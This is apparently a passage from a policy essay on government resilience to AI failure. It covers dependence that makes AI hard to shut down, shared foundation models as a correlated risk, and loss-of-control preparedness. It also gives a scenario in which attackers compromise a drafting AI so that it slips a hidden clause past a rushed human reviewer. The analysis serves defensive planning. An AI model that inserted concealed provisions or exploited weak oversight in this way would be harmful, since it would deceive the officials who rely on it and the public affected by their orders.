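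AI becomes harder to switch off as dependence on it grows. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a cycle in which AI sets the pace of work, people then need more AI to keep up, and essential services eventually can't do without it. Switching it off would then be like switching off the power grid, possible but ruinous. Gruetzemacher calls a similar process "slow capture", in which people also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. The Defense Department took 220 days to announce that it had stopped using Claude, while rivals competed for the contracts and the old system kept running. A chatbot that drafts emails is easier to replace, so counting both as "AI use" hides most of the difficulty of replacing AI.

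A government that buys AI from several suppliers may also be depending on a single model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI products which share models, data or infrastructure may share their vulnerabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a wide range of applications rely on a small number of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build specific products. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. If the three are independent, the chance that all three are compromised at once is one in a thousand. If all three resell the same model, and the flaw is in the model, the chance is one in ten. A minister with contracts from three companies may not know which case applies.

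A replacement also needs testing before anyone should trust it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, tests and safeguards designed for one system may not suit the next. If they don't, an emergency replacement has to wait for new tests or go in without them. After a compromise, officials would have more reason than usual to insist on the tests.

The response may also fail if a single capability is missing. In the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues rated, a government could need up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which has a substitute. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be about 28 percent. Far fewer were indispensable in the biological scenarios. The team also judged that governments could use few of the capabilities in time unless they had prepared them in advance, and that governments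 were least ready for loss of control and concentration of power.

Some evidence suggests that most governments haven't prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, reviewed 24 countries' public documents up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling how organisations deploy them. It also found particularly clear gaps in emergency response. The review left out military AI and used only public documents, so some governments may have better plans that they keep secret. I wouldn't expect many to, since hospitals and utilities need to know a shutdown plan to follow it.

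Still, officials rarely need to replace everything at once. After the DigiNotar breach, the Dutch land registry kept its computers and had people check only the step that a forger could abuse. Ministers can also accept worse service for a while. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be readier to order a shutdown if they know society can bear it, so stocks of food and medicine and a rehearsed paper process could help them decide sooner as well as carry out the shutdown faster. The premise therefore holds for shallow uses of AI, but for deep ones only where a government has paid for a fallback beforehand.

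### How much a faster decision would save

An invented emergency, in which a ministry has to get money to a large number of people, shows how slower recognition and delivery affect the total response time. With tools that everyone can rightly trust, officials take 3 days to recognise the crisis, 10 to decide and 30 to deliver. In the second column, the emergency is a hidden compromise, and staff work by hand once they discover it. Recognition there takes 84 days, as long as the Australian government took to learn of the Medicare portal intrusion. Delivery takes 75 days, a figure from the benefits ministry whose 1,000 officials process every claim themselves.

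| Stage | Trusted tools | Hidden compromise, manual fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | 3 days | 84 days |
| Decision | 10 days | 10 days |
| Delivery | 30 days | 75 days |
| Total | 43 days | 169 days |
| Total if the decision takes half as long | 38 days | 164 days |
| Time saved | 5 days (12 percent) | 5 days (3 percent) |

The compromise adds 126 days, 81 in recognition and 45 in delivery. Halving the recognition time in the second column would save 42 days, and halving the delivery time would save 37 or 38. Even if Parliament passed the law in an hour, the total would still be about 159 days. If the tools had failed openly, with the same manual fallback, the total would have been 88 days, so concealment adds more delay here than the loss of the software does.

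The percentages understate the value of a quick decision when losses grow exponentially. If losses double every 20 days, acting five days sooner cuts the final loss by about 16 percent in both columns, because the reduction depends on the number of days saved and not on their share of the total. But few harms keep doubling for 169 days. A bank run, for example, ends when the bank has no money left. If a harm goes unnoticed for 84 days, the five days that parliament saves may come after most of the damage.

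The figures also depend on disputable assumptions. An optimist could assume that a ministry recognises the compromise in 7 days and, with a second supplier ready, delivers in 35. With 10 days to decide, the total would be 52 days, not much worse than in the first column. A pessimist could instead use the nine months that the SolarWinds intrusion went unrecognised. Deciding faster would matter little in any of these versions, because it could save at most ten days.

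Officials might also recognise the emergency and the compromise at different times. If an epidemic is obvious on day 3 and nobody suspects the payment system until day 84, the government will decide by day 13 and finish delivering by day 43, as in the first column. Its records will show a fast and successful response, even though some of the money will have gone to thieves.

### Two governments

In the first scenario, every AI system a government uses stops on a Monday morning. Staff and people trying to use public services notice within minutes. Parliament can still meet, because it needs only members and a room. Whether the state acts in time depends almost entirely on how well it can work without AI.

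Speed helps this government a lot, because a quick law can reduce the remaining work. Parliament could tell banks to repeat last month's benefit payments without new checks, and extend every licence that is about to expire. Some people who no longer qualify would get money, and anybody who lost a job last week would get nothing until staff reached their claim. The banks' own systems would also have to be working, and they might not be if they ran on the same model. But a single vote, which a legislature can hold in a day, would replace millions of individual decisions.

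In the second government the AI keeps working. Hackers have cut the power to a region, and the energy minister needs an order that lets the grid operator take over private generators. An AI system drafts it in minutes. The order is clear, cites the right statute and does what the minister asked. It also stays in force until somebody revokes it, and it lets "approved operators" connect equipment to the grid without the usual security inspection. The hackers had compromised the AI system to get that last clause into the order.

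An official has twenty minutes to approve the text. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has good enough information, enough time to study it, and the power to change what happens. This official has the power to strike out the clause, but twenty minutes is too short to ask an engineer about it, and the explanatory note comes from the same AI system that drafted the text. The order takes effect that evening. The government scores very well on recognition, decision and delivery time, even though the official could not properly check the clause.

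Whether it should have taken longer depends on the odds of someone spotting the clause. Suppose people who read the draft independently have a one in five chance each day of spotting it.

| Time allowed for reading | Chance that the clause survives |
| --- | --- |
| 1 day | 80 percent |
| 5 days | 33 percent |
| 10 days | 11 percent |

So cutting the decision from ten days to five, as in the earlier comparison, triples the chance that a harmful clause gets through. The faster decision may still be better, because most drafts would be sound and each day of delay leaves people without power. If one draft in a hundred contains such a clause, the faster decision is better unless the clause would do more than about 2,300 times the harm of a day's delay. If officials have reason to think the figure is one in ten, the threshold falls to about 230. A clause that let attackers black out the whole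 country for weeks could plausibly do that much harm, but one that steered a contract to a friend would not.

The calculation assumes that the readers work independently of the AI system. If they rely on it to tell them whether the order is safe, their chance of spotting the clause falls towards zero, and ten days of scrutiny achieves little more than twenty minutes would.

Speed becomes useful again once somebody has found the clause, because the government can then revoke the order as quickly as it made it. South Korea's Assembly voted down martial law within hours, but its members knew what they were voting against. The second government would do better to let ministers sign at once and have the order lapse after a week unless people who did not use the drafting tool have read it and agreed to renew it. The region would get its power back just as soon, and the order would still be read.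 But the lapse would end only the permission, so engineers would still have to find any equipment the attackers had connected to the grid during that week.
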